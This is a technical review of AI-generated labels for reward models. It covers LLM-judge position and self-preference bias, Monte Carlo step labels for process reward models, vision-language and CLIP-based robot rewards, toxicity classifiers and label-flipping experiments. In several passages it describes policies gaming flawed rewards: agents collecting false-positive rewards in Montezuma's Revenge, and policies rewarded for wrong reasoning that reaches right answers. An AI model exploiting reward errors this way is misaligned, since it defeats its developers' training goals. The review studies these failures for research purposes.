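Many judges are sensitive to the order of the two responses. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that prefers the same response in both orders gives each position one win, so only verdicts that follow position can move the share away from one half. Leaving ties aside, a difference of 0.192 means that Qwen 3 8B's verdicts followed position in at least 38% of the pairs. Its verdicts were still consistent when the researchers repeated the same queries, with a reliability above 0.95.

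The size of the bias depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a departure of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, and found 908 comparisons on which its verdict depended on the order. On 794 of these, the model favoured whichever summary came second in both orders, and on one it favoured whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini had a departure of 0.047 on MT-Bench, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that swapping two long texts changed its verdict on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset. Part of the contrast may come from the measures, because reversals that favour the first position offset those that favour the second in the share of wins, while both kinds add to the count of changed verdicts.

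Shuffling the order turns this bias into nearly random error, but the error can be large. If all the changes on the long texts were reversals, a single query in random order would give a random verdict on 78.7% of pairs, so the error rate would be at least 39%. By the formula for random flips, a close pair would then need about 22 times as many labels. Querying the judge in both orders and discarding pairs with contradictory verdicts avoids these errors, but in this case it would leave only about a fifth of the data.

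Judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes ten runs of two judges on the same items at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. One judge's verdicts varied between runs on about 21% of items, and the other's on about 7.5%. Averaging several verdicts, as DeepSeek did for its helpfulness reward model, reduces this kind of error.

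Length bias appears to have shrunk. Across all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict, compared with much larger effects in work from 2023. But they used only one grading instruction and did not control for answer quality. If the shorter answers in a benchmark happen to be better, a judge biased toward length may show no correlation. Estimating the bias b requires pairs of answers whose quality is known.

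Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, raises the same problem, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they are good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores that ten judges gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers. The raw differences ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses one kind of control, subtracting a reference score for the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses another, comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank it gets from outside judges.

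*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out another way to mistake a judge's errors for self-preference. Judges tend to err on questions they can't answer themselves, which are also the questions on which their own answers are bad. A judge that is guessing will then choose its own bad answer about half the time. The researchers therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

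On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39.1%, but this was only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Across four earlier experimental designs, about half of the published effects lost statistical significance. (The often more striking figure of 89.6% is hard to use, because the paper's abstract and introduction define it differently.)

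The results for the Qwen2.5 family suggest that the remaining bias may grow as judges improve. The raw rate at which a judge chose its own inferior answer fell from 49.8% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% for the one with 32 billion, but the part due to self-preference rose from about zero to 11.9 points. A panel of three other language models decided which answers were inferior on this benchmark, so any bias that the panel shares with the judge would distort these figures.

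In training data, self-preference matters most when a pair contains answers from different models, as in UltraFeedback. If one policy wrote both answers, the judge cannot favour one because of who wrote it, although it may still favour the one closer to its own style. Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

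### AI feedback and human feedback after training

None of these audits tested a policy trained on the labels. The best-known comparison that did is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google. They asked a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They trained one reward model on these AI labels and another on existing human labels, then used each to train a smaller language model by reinforcement learning.

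Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 71% of comparisons, and preferred the human-feedback policy's summaries to that model's in 73%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about half the time. In dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning.

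These results made a good case that AI labels could replace human ones when the goal is output that people like overall. The AI labels for summaries matched human preferences only about 78% of the time, so the labels evidently didn't need to agree exactly, which fits the analysis of random flips. But an overall win rate can't show whether the two policies made the same mistakes, especially mistakes that raters don't notice. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a careful reader can mark the exact line where a solution goes wrong.

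### Labels for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Human step labels are expensive because people have to check every line. The main collection of them is PRM800K, which OpenAI published in 2023.

Monte Carlo labelling uses a calculation instead of a human reader to label the steps of a solution. It requires a problem with a known final answer and a solution divided into steps. To label a step, the developer cuts the solution off after it and has a language model, called the completer, finish the solution several times, often eight. A program then compares the final answers with the known one. Under hard labelling, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Under soft labelling, the step's label is the fraction of completions that reach it.

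This procedure estimates the completer's chance of success from that point, which is different from whether the step is correct. Let v be the probability that one completion reaches the right answer. With K completions, the hard label is "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − v)^K

If a step contains an arithmetic slip that the completer notices and repairs one time in ten, then with K = 8 completions the step is labeled "correct" 57% of the time. If a correct step begins the solution to a very difficult problem, and the completer finishes it successfully one time in twenty, the step is labeled "incorrect" 66% of the time. More completions reduce the second error but increase the first. With K = 64, the step with the slip would almost always be labeled "correct".

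In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels for 3,400 solutions. The Monte Carlo labels often placed the first error too early on problems that the completer seldom solved. Labels from a capable completer in the Qwen family also tended to place the first error too late on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the earlier mistakes. These labelling errors are systematic, since they depend on the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the completer.

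A stronger completer doesn't necessarily give better labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often hard Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67% across seven completers. Two general-purpose Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, both scored 61.0%, below a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

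### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared all three sources of step labels. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They produced two sets of AI labels for the same 860,000 examples, one by Monte Carlo and one with a 72-billion-parameter language model as judge. The human labels covered about 264,000 examples from PRM800K.

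They tested the resulting reward models in two ways. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything. In best-of-8, a policy writes eight solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of picks with the right final answer.

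| Source of labels | Examples | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1, ProcessBench | Right answers, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scores on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, are consistent with the labels used in training. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, as if it had learned that steps in hard problems are usually wrong. The model trained on judge labels accepted almost all correct solutions but missed most errors. The order was different on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, where Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels.

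The difference between the Monte Carlo and judge results comes from the labels, since both used the same solutions. The comparison with human labels is less controlled, because PRM800K contains different solutions to different problems. Still, the human-labelled data gave better results on the two harder sets, even though it came only from MATH, a set of competition problems, and was less than a third of the size.

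Some of the judge's ability was also lost in training. Used directly on ProcessBench, the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2, higher than the model trained on human labels. The much smaller reward model trained on the judge's labels scored only 46.5. Wrong labels alone therefore can't explain that reward model's weakness.

The two tests give different results because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and only because two mistakes cancel out. A reward model that detects the mistakes gives this solution a low score and picks a wrong answer instead, while one that ignores the reasoning and guesses whether the final answer is right may pick the correct one. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand, they found faulty reasoning in a substantial share, which was larger for harder problems. Monte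 Carlo labels suit best-of-8 particularly well because both measure whether solutions reach the right answer.

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The reward model trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2% of these, averaged over the four problem sets. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an open collection of Monte Carlo labels, located it in 3.8%. A policy trained against a reward model with this weakness could receive high rewards for bad reasoning as long as the answer was right.

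The best-of-8 ranking deserves little weight. All three models did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels is an average over seven benchmarks, and about 70% of it comes from Minerva Math. The results also depend on how step scores are combined. The researchers multiplied them, but Monte Carlo models did better when only the last step's score was used, since that score already estimates the chance of a right answer.

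In mathematics, AI labels did about as well as human labels on the overall result, which supports Lee and colleagues' finding. But they did much worse when the test was whether the reward model could find a specific error, which limits that finding.

### Removing errors from step labels

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two AI labellers, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples. The model trained on the rest clearly outperformed the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly equalled the one trained on all the judge labels.

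Like a panel of labellers, the filter helps only where the two methods make different errors. They often do, because a completer's ability to repair a mistake doesn't directly affect a judge that reads the step itself. But the filter probably discards a larger share of the difficult problems, because the two methods disagree most on those.

The researchers filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million and used them to train a reward model of the same size. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, above the majority vote. The model had nearly six times as many examples as PRM800K provides, so these results don't show that the filtered labels were more accurate than human ones. Hard and soft labels performed similarly on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below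 1 on a correct step is a mistake.

*SCAN* corrects the labels using the completer's own success rate instead of the large judge. It labels steps only in problems that the completer solves fairly often, where Monte Carlo labels are more reliable. Near the first apparent error it uses soft labels, since the true error is often a step or two earlier. It divides each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, so that a weak completer's general lack of skill doesn't lower the label, and caps the result at 1. For example, if a completer solves a problem half the time from the beginning and three times in eight from a given step, the label becomes 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75.

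With 197,000 examples from small models, Ding and colleagues reached an F1 score of 59.1, against 56.5 for a model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. Their abstract reports an improvement of 39.2 points, but that is relative to the base model prompted to act as a judge, which scored 19.9, so that gain does not measure the benefit of cleaning the labels. The advantage over human labels comes from the easier problems. The model scored 80.9 against 68.2 on GSM8K, but 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench, and the two were practically equal on Omni-MATH.

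Xie and colleagues use a language model to detect repaired mistakes. The model reads each completion that reached the right answer and checks whether it got there by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with human labels only modestly, to between 67% and 71%, but the F1 score of a reward model trained on 128,000 solutions rose from 30.4 to 44.3. The small change in the overall error rate evidently had a large effect because it removed errors of one recurring kind.

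In a second stage, the researchers used the reward model to revise its own training labels. Wherever its score differed from a label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score and trained again, which brought F1 to 57.4. They assumed that once the first stage had removed most of the noise, a strong disagreement was more likely to mean a wrong label than a wrong prediction. That assumption is doubtful as a general rule, even though the results improved, because about 30% of the labels still contradicted human annotators in the researchers' own audit. Like Cleanlab, the procedure misses systematic errors that the model has fully learned.

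## Case studies of recognition models used as labellers

A recognition model's labels, like Monte Carlo labels, only roughly match what the developer wants to know. An image model can label a robot's task as finished too early because the camera image resembles the goal, and a text model can flag a harmless sentence as abusive because it contains words that often appear in abuse. The damage from such a mistake depends partly on whether the developer uses the model to label training pairs, give rewards directly or filter data.

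### Comparing images in RL-VLM-F

An early example of labelling pairs comes from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, who trained simulated robots without human labels. The developer writes a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the method then repeats a cycle:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores an image of each state it reaches.
2. At regular intervals the program draws random pairs of images from the store. For the drawer task it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 simulation steps, up to a total of 20,000.
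3. A vision-language model describes both images and compares them with the goal. A second prompt repeats this analysis and asks for a 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, a 1 if the second is, and a −1 if the analysis is unsure or finds no difference.
4. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. The new reward model rescores all the stored experience, and the policy continues training on the new rewards.

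Labelling therefore continues while the policy learns, unlike in the usual procedure for language models. If the policy finds a way to earn undeserved rewards, images of the new behaviour enter the store and the vision-language model may rate them lower, but only if it recognises the behaviour as bad.

The reward model's last layer keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the reward gap between two items is at most 2 and the predicted preference is at most σ(2), or about 0.88, however consistent the verdicts on the pair are.

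Wang and colleagues checked the labels against preferences computed from each simulator's own reward function. In all seven tasks, the vision-language model gave more correct labels than wrong ones. When the two images differed more in progress, it generally gave more correct answers and fewer wrong or undecided ones. Errors were therefore most common when the images showed similar progress, where a reversed label does the least harm.

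The policies learned to balance a pole, open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole, fold a cloth, straighten a rope and move a glass of water. They did at least as well as policies trained on the simulator's preferences on every task except folding the cloth. Gemini-Pro labelled the other six tasks but performed poorly on cloth images, so the researchers used GPT-4V for that task, with a usage quota that limited them to 500 queries.

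On the sweeping task, the vision-language model's labels gave better results than the simulator's preferences. The researchers suspect this is because the simulator's reward function includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do. If so, some of the labels they counted as errors were better than the reference labels.

The researchers also made labelling easier for the drawer, ball and cube tasks by moving the camera to show the object clearly, starting the gripper near it and making the robot's arm invisible. With a real robot, they would need image editing to remove the arm from the images. But both vision-language models are now several generations old, so current ones may need less help.

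The policies did worse on every task when the researchers had the same vision-language model score each image from 0 to 1 instead of comparing two images. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores gave a reward of zero throughout a successful attempt, probably because most of the scores were 0. A comparison can still be informative when both images show failure, because one drawer may be slightly further open than the other.

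### The effect of discarding undecided pairs

Discarding the pairs marked −1 makes the remaining labels more accurate but changes which pairs the reward model learns from. Suppose half the pairs are close and half are clear. On close pairs the vision-language model is right 30% of the time, wrong 20% and undecided 50%, and on clear pairs it is right 85% of the time, wrong 5% and undecided 10%. If it guessed at random on the undecided pairs, 72.5% of all labels would be correct. Discarding those pairs raises the figure to 82% but reduces the share of close pairs from half of the data to 36%.

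Discarding a pair also has a different effect from recording a tie, because a soft label of 0.5 would pull the two scores together. If the pair is discarded, the gap between the scores depends on what the reward model has learned from other pairs, and the model may score two nearly identical states quite differently. The learned rewards in *RL-VLM-F* had many dips along successful attempts, but the paper did not test whether recording ties would have smoothed them out.

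The pairs that a vision-language model leaves undecided are not a random sample. If the model cannot see small spills, for example, it may find no difference between a full glass and one that has lost a few drops. Discarding such pairs removes examples that could have taught the reward model to penalise spilling. An audit of the remaining labels would not reveal the problem, because discarding pairs does not make those labels wrong. Sending the undecided pairs to a person would help, but it would not catch the pairs that the model labels confidently and wrongly.

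### Similarity scores from image-text models

Some developers skip the labels and calculate the reward directly from an image-text model such as CLIP. CLIP converts an image into a vector u and a sentence into a vector v, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between u and v, u · v / (|u||v|). In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on these scores solved only the pole-balancing task.

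Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, investigated why such rewards fail. Their agents played Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter while following a written walkthrough one instruction at a time. In addition to the game's own reward, the agents earned a reward when CLIP, fine-tuned on recordings of expert play, scored their recent behaviour as similar to the current instruction.

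The researchers tested the scores by altering matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played recordings backwards and changed "do" to "do not" in the instructions. They also joined two tasks, then swapped their order or removed one of them in only the recording or only the text. The altered pairs still received high scores, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

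Huang and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is that the score depends too much on shared words, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" look similar although they lead to different outcomes. The second is that the score is insensitive to how the parts of a task fit together, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a reward for only picking up the tool. One of the tests is less convincing than the others because it pairs a recording of two tasks with an instruction for only the first, and the recording does show the agent following that instruction.

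The same errors appeared during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs. In all three games, agents with the similarity reward scored lower than agents with no extra reward, although in Montezuma's Revenge the difference was very small.

The researchers attribute these results mainly to false positives, but there were also many false negatives in Minigrid, and in Crafter the walkthrough was a handicap. It gave instructions in a fixed order, but the game requires players to react to events such as zombie attacks, which the walkthrough didn't mention. Even perfectly accurate rewards for following it might have lowered the score.

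This matters for the paper's claim that agents can perform badly even when the reward model has a precision of 0.98 on test data, meaning that only 2% of the rewards it gives there are undeserved. That figure comes from Crafter, and it is also hard to reconcile with the recall of 0.97 and F1 score of 0.85 reported for the same model, which imply a precision of about 0.76. The underlying point still holds, because a reward model's precision on expert recordings is a poor guide to its precision on the strange behaviour of an untrained agent.

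### Simulated reward models

Huang and colleagues got better evidence by replacing the image-text model with simulated reward models in Montezuma's Revenge. These read the agent's position directly from the game, so the researchers could choose exactly which errors the models made. The agents had to escape through a door that required a key. Most agents also received a novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

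With the novelty reward alone, every agent learned to escape. Adding a perfect reward for completing each instruction in order kept the success rate at 100% and made learning slightly faster. Adding a reward model that also gave a small reward for coming near a target lowered the success rate to 73.3%. An agent falling off a cliff could pass close enough to a target to be rewarded. The worst simulated reward model rewarded completing instructions in any order, and only 16.7% of the agents trained with it escaped. Agents kept returning to the door for the final instruction's reward without having collected the key.

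Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Agents with only the novelty reward all escaped, and they argue that such an agent is in the same position as one whose reward model misses every success. But false negatives do little harm only when the agent has another way to find the goal, which here was the novelty reward. Without it, agents with no instruction reward never escaped, whereas agents with the perfect instruction reward always did.

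In a separate comparison, the researchers either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false rewards over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the comparison is uneven because a map has far more locations than the walkthrough has targets.

The theoretical argument treats the extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 from ten steps away and 0.37 from 100 steps away. A false positive that makes a state 100 steps away look ten steps away therefore more than doubles its apparent value. An earlier theorem limits how much performance can suffer if such estimates meet a condition that rules out overestimates. A single overestimate can violate that condition, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees the limit, but this doesn't prove that performance will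 fall.

The simulations also show that accurate rewards can slow learning if the criterion is poor. Agents with only the perfect instruction reward learned more slowly than those with only the novelty reward. The instruction-rewarded agents followed the walkthrough down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the novelty-seeking agents found that they could jump straight to a rope.

### The proposed remedy

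Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It replaces the continuous similarity score with a single payment, made only when the score passes a threshold q, after which the agent moves on to the next instruction. It also reduces the payment for instructions that the image-text model seems to detect too often:

reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0)

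The term 1[score ≥ q] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. p is the share of steps at which the model detected that instruction in the previous round of training. If the model detected "climb the ladder" at 30% of steps in that round, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

The researchers chose q from the scores of correctly matched pairs, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. This limits false negatives, but the number of false positives depends on how highly the model scores mismatched pairs, which cannot be determined from the matched pairs.

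The table gives results for one of the two reward models tested, the one whose only input is the latest frame. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
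| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the similarity reward's score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter, where agents must repeat actions such as drinking water and the term p penalises this repetition. The comparison with novelty alone is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use an image-text model at all. BiMI with novelty did much better than novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. The second reward model, which uses changes over time, gave the same pattern.

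### Success labels in VLAW

A yes-or-no label can also select examples for a policy to imitate. A false positive then trains the policy to copy a failure, and a false negative leaves out a good example. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used labels this way to train a real robot arm to stack blocks, open books, wipe a whiteboard, scoop snacks and draw circles.

In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 attempts at each kind of task, and the researchers recorded which ones succeeded. They used the recordings to fine-tune a world model, which generates video of what the robot's cameras would show after a given series of movements. The policy then made 500 attempts per task inside the world model. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, labelled each video as a success or a failure. The researchers then trained the policy on the successful attempts, both real and simulated.

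Qwen3-VL-4B was not accurate enough without further training, so the researchers fine-tuned it on the success labels from the first round. They also found that asking for a plain yes or no let too many failures through. On 40 attempts that they labelled by hand, the plain answers compared with the human labels as follows:

| Human label | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
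| Failure | 8 | 10 |

In its plain answers, the model labelled 23 attempts as successes and people found 22, so its total was not overly optimistic, though Guo and colleagues describe the answers that way. However, it often accepted the wrong attempts. Only 65% of the accepted attempts were real successes, compared with 55% of the whole sample, so the filter was only a little better than choosing at random. The sample is small, and the true share of failures among accepted attempts could plausibly be from about 19% to 55%.

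The researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. If the model's plain answer was "yes" whenever "yes" was more likely than "no", the stricter rule could only reject attempts that the plain answers had accepted, so it could not recover any of the seven missed successes and may have missed more. For example, if it had rejected six of the eight false positives and four of the 15 true positives, 85% of the accepted attempts would have been real successes, but half of all successes would have been lost. *VLAW* can tolerate such losses because simulated attempts are easy to generate. However, the remaining successes may be mostly those that are easy to recognise, like the pairs that remain in *RL-VLM-F*.

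Even if the labeller judges every video correctly, the world model can cause false positives by showing a success where the real robot would have failed. The researchers tested this by replaying recorded movements in the world model and comparing the results with what had really happened. When fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, the world model turned 11 of 20 failed interactions with objects into successes. After the researchers added the policy's own attempts to the training data, it did so for only one of the 20.

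Despite these errors, the policy trained with simulated attempts improved from an average success rate of 46% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% for a policy that learned only from successful real attempts. The researchers did not train a policy with the plain answers, so it isn't known how much of this improvement came from the threshold.

### Toxicity classifiers

Errors in a recognition model, such as a toxicity classifier, can affect a language model even when nobody uses the classifier as a reward. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used toxicity classifiers in three ways without training a reward model. They filtered a language model's training data with the Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. The strictest setting kept only 22% of the documents. They also had the language model write up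 to four continuations and returned the first that a second classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. Finally, they used a small classifier to steer generation by adjusting the language model's internal representations.

Output filtering is the closest of these methods to optimising a reward, because it chooses among several outputs by their scores. According to the Perspective API, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would count as toxic fell from 44% to 5% with filtering. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average.

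After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the outputs that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless. Many of these outputs mentioned particular groups of people. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier scored as more likely toxic than not. Toxicity researchers call a harmless text flagged as toxic a false positive, because the classifier's task is to detect toxicity. If the score were used as a reward, the same mistake would be a false negative.

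Some increase in the share of mistaken flags is expected as a model improves. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of outputs are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only one output in a thousand is toxic, the figure drops to 8%, although the classifier hasn't changed. An audit of a labeller on the original policy's outputs can therefore become misleading once training has removed the faults that the labeller detects well.

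The classifier's errors also affected what the language model could write. Welbl and colleagues measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts a text less well. Before data filtering, the loss was almost identical for text about male and female actors. Filtering raised both losses, but the increase was larger for text about women. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. Even before filtering, the model predicted African-American English less well, probably because only 0.07% of its training documents were in that dialect.

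*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar pattern across several detoxification methods, including one that uses a toxicity classifier during generation. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations of text in African-American English, and the problem grew with stronger detoxification. According to the paper, the methods often treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity, so they steer models away from both.

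The same bias can distort the evaluation of the finished model. Welbl and colleagues prompted the most strictly filtered model with tweets in both dialects. According to the Perspective API, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic was 22% for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave them similar average toxicity scores, 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

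Average loss can also hide such a bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's outputs, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than −log(ε) / n for a document of n tokens (words or parts of words). With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter that met this condition could therefore reject every text about female actors and barely raise the average loss.

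### Separating label errors from other causes

*RL-VLM-F* is a fairly direct test of replacing one labeller with another. It used the same learning algorithm and settings to train policies on a vision-language model's preferences and on the simulator's, so the difference in results mainly reflects the labels. It cannot show which label errors mattered, because it did not correct one kind of error while leaving the others in place. The similarity scores are harder to compare with the preference labels, because both the model and the form of the reward differ.

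*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* uses simulated reward models to isolate particular errors, and it gives good evidence that false positives can trap an agent. But it programs these errors directly into the reward, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on wrong labels would learn the same errors or average some of them out.

In *VLAW*, the advantage over learning from real successes alone combines the effects of more data, a better world model and the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Data filtering for toxicity has a similar problem, because the strictest filter removed 78% of the training data as well as changing its content. A model trained on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the damage came from having less data. This comparison would be especially useful for African-American English, because any large cut might do more damage for a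 dialect that is already rare.

To attribute a fault in a policy to wrong labels, researchers need two reward models trained on the same outputs, with labels that differ only in a known set of errors, and a policy trained with each reward model.

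## Experiments that corrupt a reward model's training labels

Several researchers have done the first half of this comparison by deliberately reversing some of the labels in a set of preference pairs and training a reward model on each version of the set.

### Swapped labels in HH-RLHF

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's 20 choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page and asked why they had preferred it. They noticed only 9% of these switches. This suggests that many preferences are weakly held, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the switch came afterwards. Wu therefore also tested how many reversed labels a reward model can tolerate.

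That experiment used the 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training pairs, picked at random, and left the test pairs unchanged. Each reward model started from one of two pretrained language models, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters or Gemma-2-2B with about 2 billion. Wu trained them with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass through the data and repeated each run with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

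Wu compared the mean reward gap on the test pairs with accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. According to a curve fitted to the results, the mean gap halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a swap rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, its accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

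According to the formula for random flips, a small reward gap should halve at a swap rate of 25% and a larger one sooner. DeBERTa's result agrees with this, but Gemma's gap halved at 32.6%, where it should have fallen to about 35% of its original size or less. Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's halving point depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The formula also assumes that the reward model fits every pair exactly, which is unlikely after one pass through the data.

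Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust to label errors. But the two models Wu compares also differ in design, pretraining and learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### What accuracy and the reward gap leave out

The 4.5-point fall in accuracy understates the damage. The DeBERTa model trained on clean labels was only about 17 points better than guessing, so the fall removed about a quarter of that advantage.

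The same problem affects an often-cited result in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four datasets, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that performance remained unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. But a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of that peak by guessing, since guesses are right half the time. If it kept 78.9%, it would be 55% accurate and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 95.4%, it would have lost about a sixth.

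The lowest of these figures came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, where the smallest model kept 88.6%. This is evidence against a simple rule that larger reward models are more robust. A chat-tuned version of the same Llama model kept 92.7%, but it had already trained on part of HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also found that label noise moved the predicted preference probabilities towards 0.5, as the theory of random flips predicts. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels improved calibration, reducing the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident.

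The mean reward gap can overstate the damage, because it can fall not only when the model ranks fewer pairs correctly but also when all the gaps shrink by the same proportion, which is harmless.

Wu also reports a more useful measure than accuracy, the share of test pairs that the corrupted and clean reward models rank differently. For DeBERTa, this was 11.3% at a swap rate of 10%, 20.4% at 30% and 43.7% at 50%. Combined with the fall in accuracy, the 11.3% figure implies that about 6.1% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% went from wrong to right. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, about 0.9 percentage points. Two reward models trained on clean labels with different seeds would probably also rank some pairs differently, so the measure needs that comparison as a baseline.

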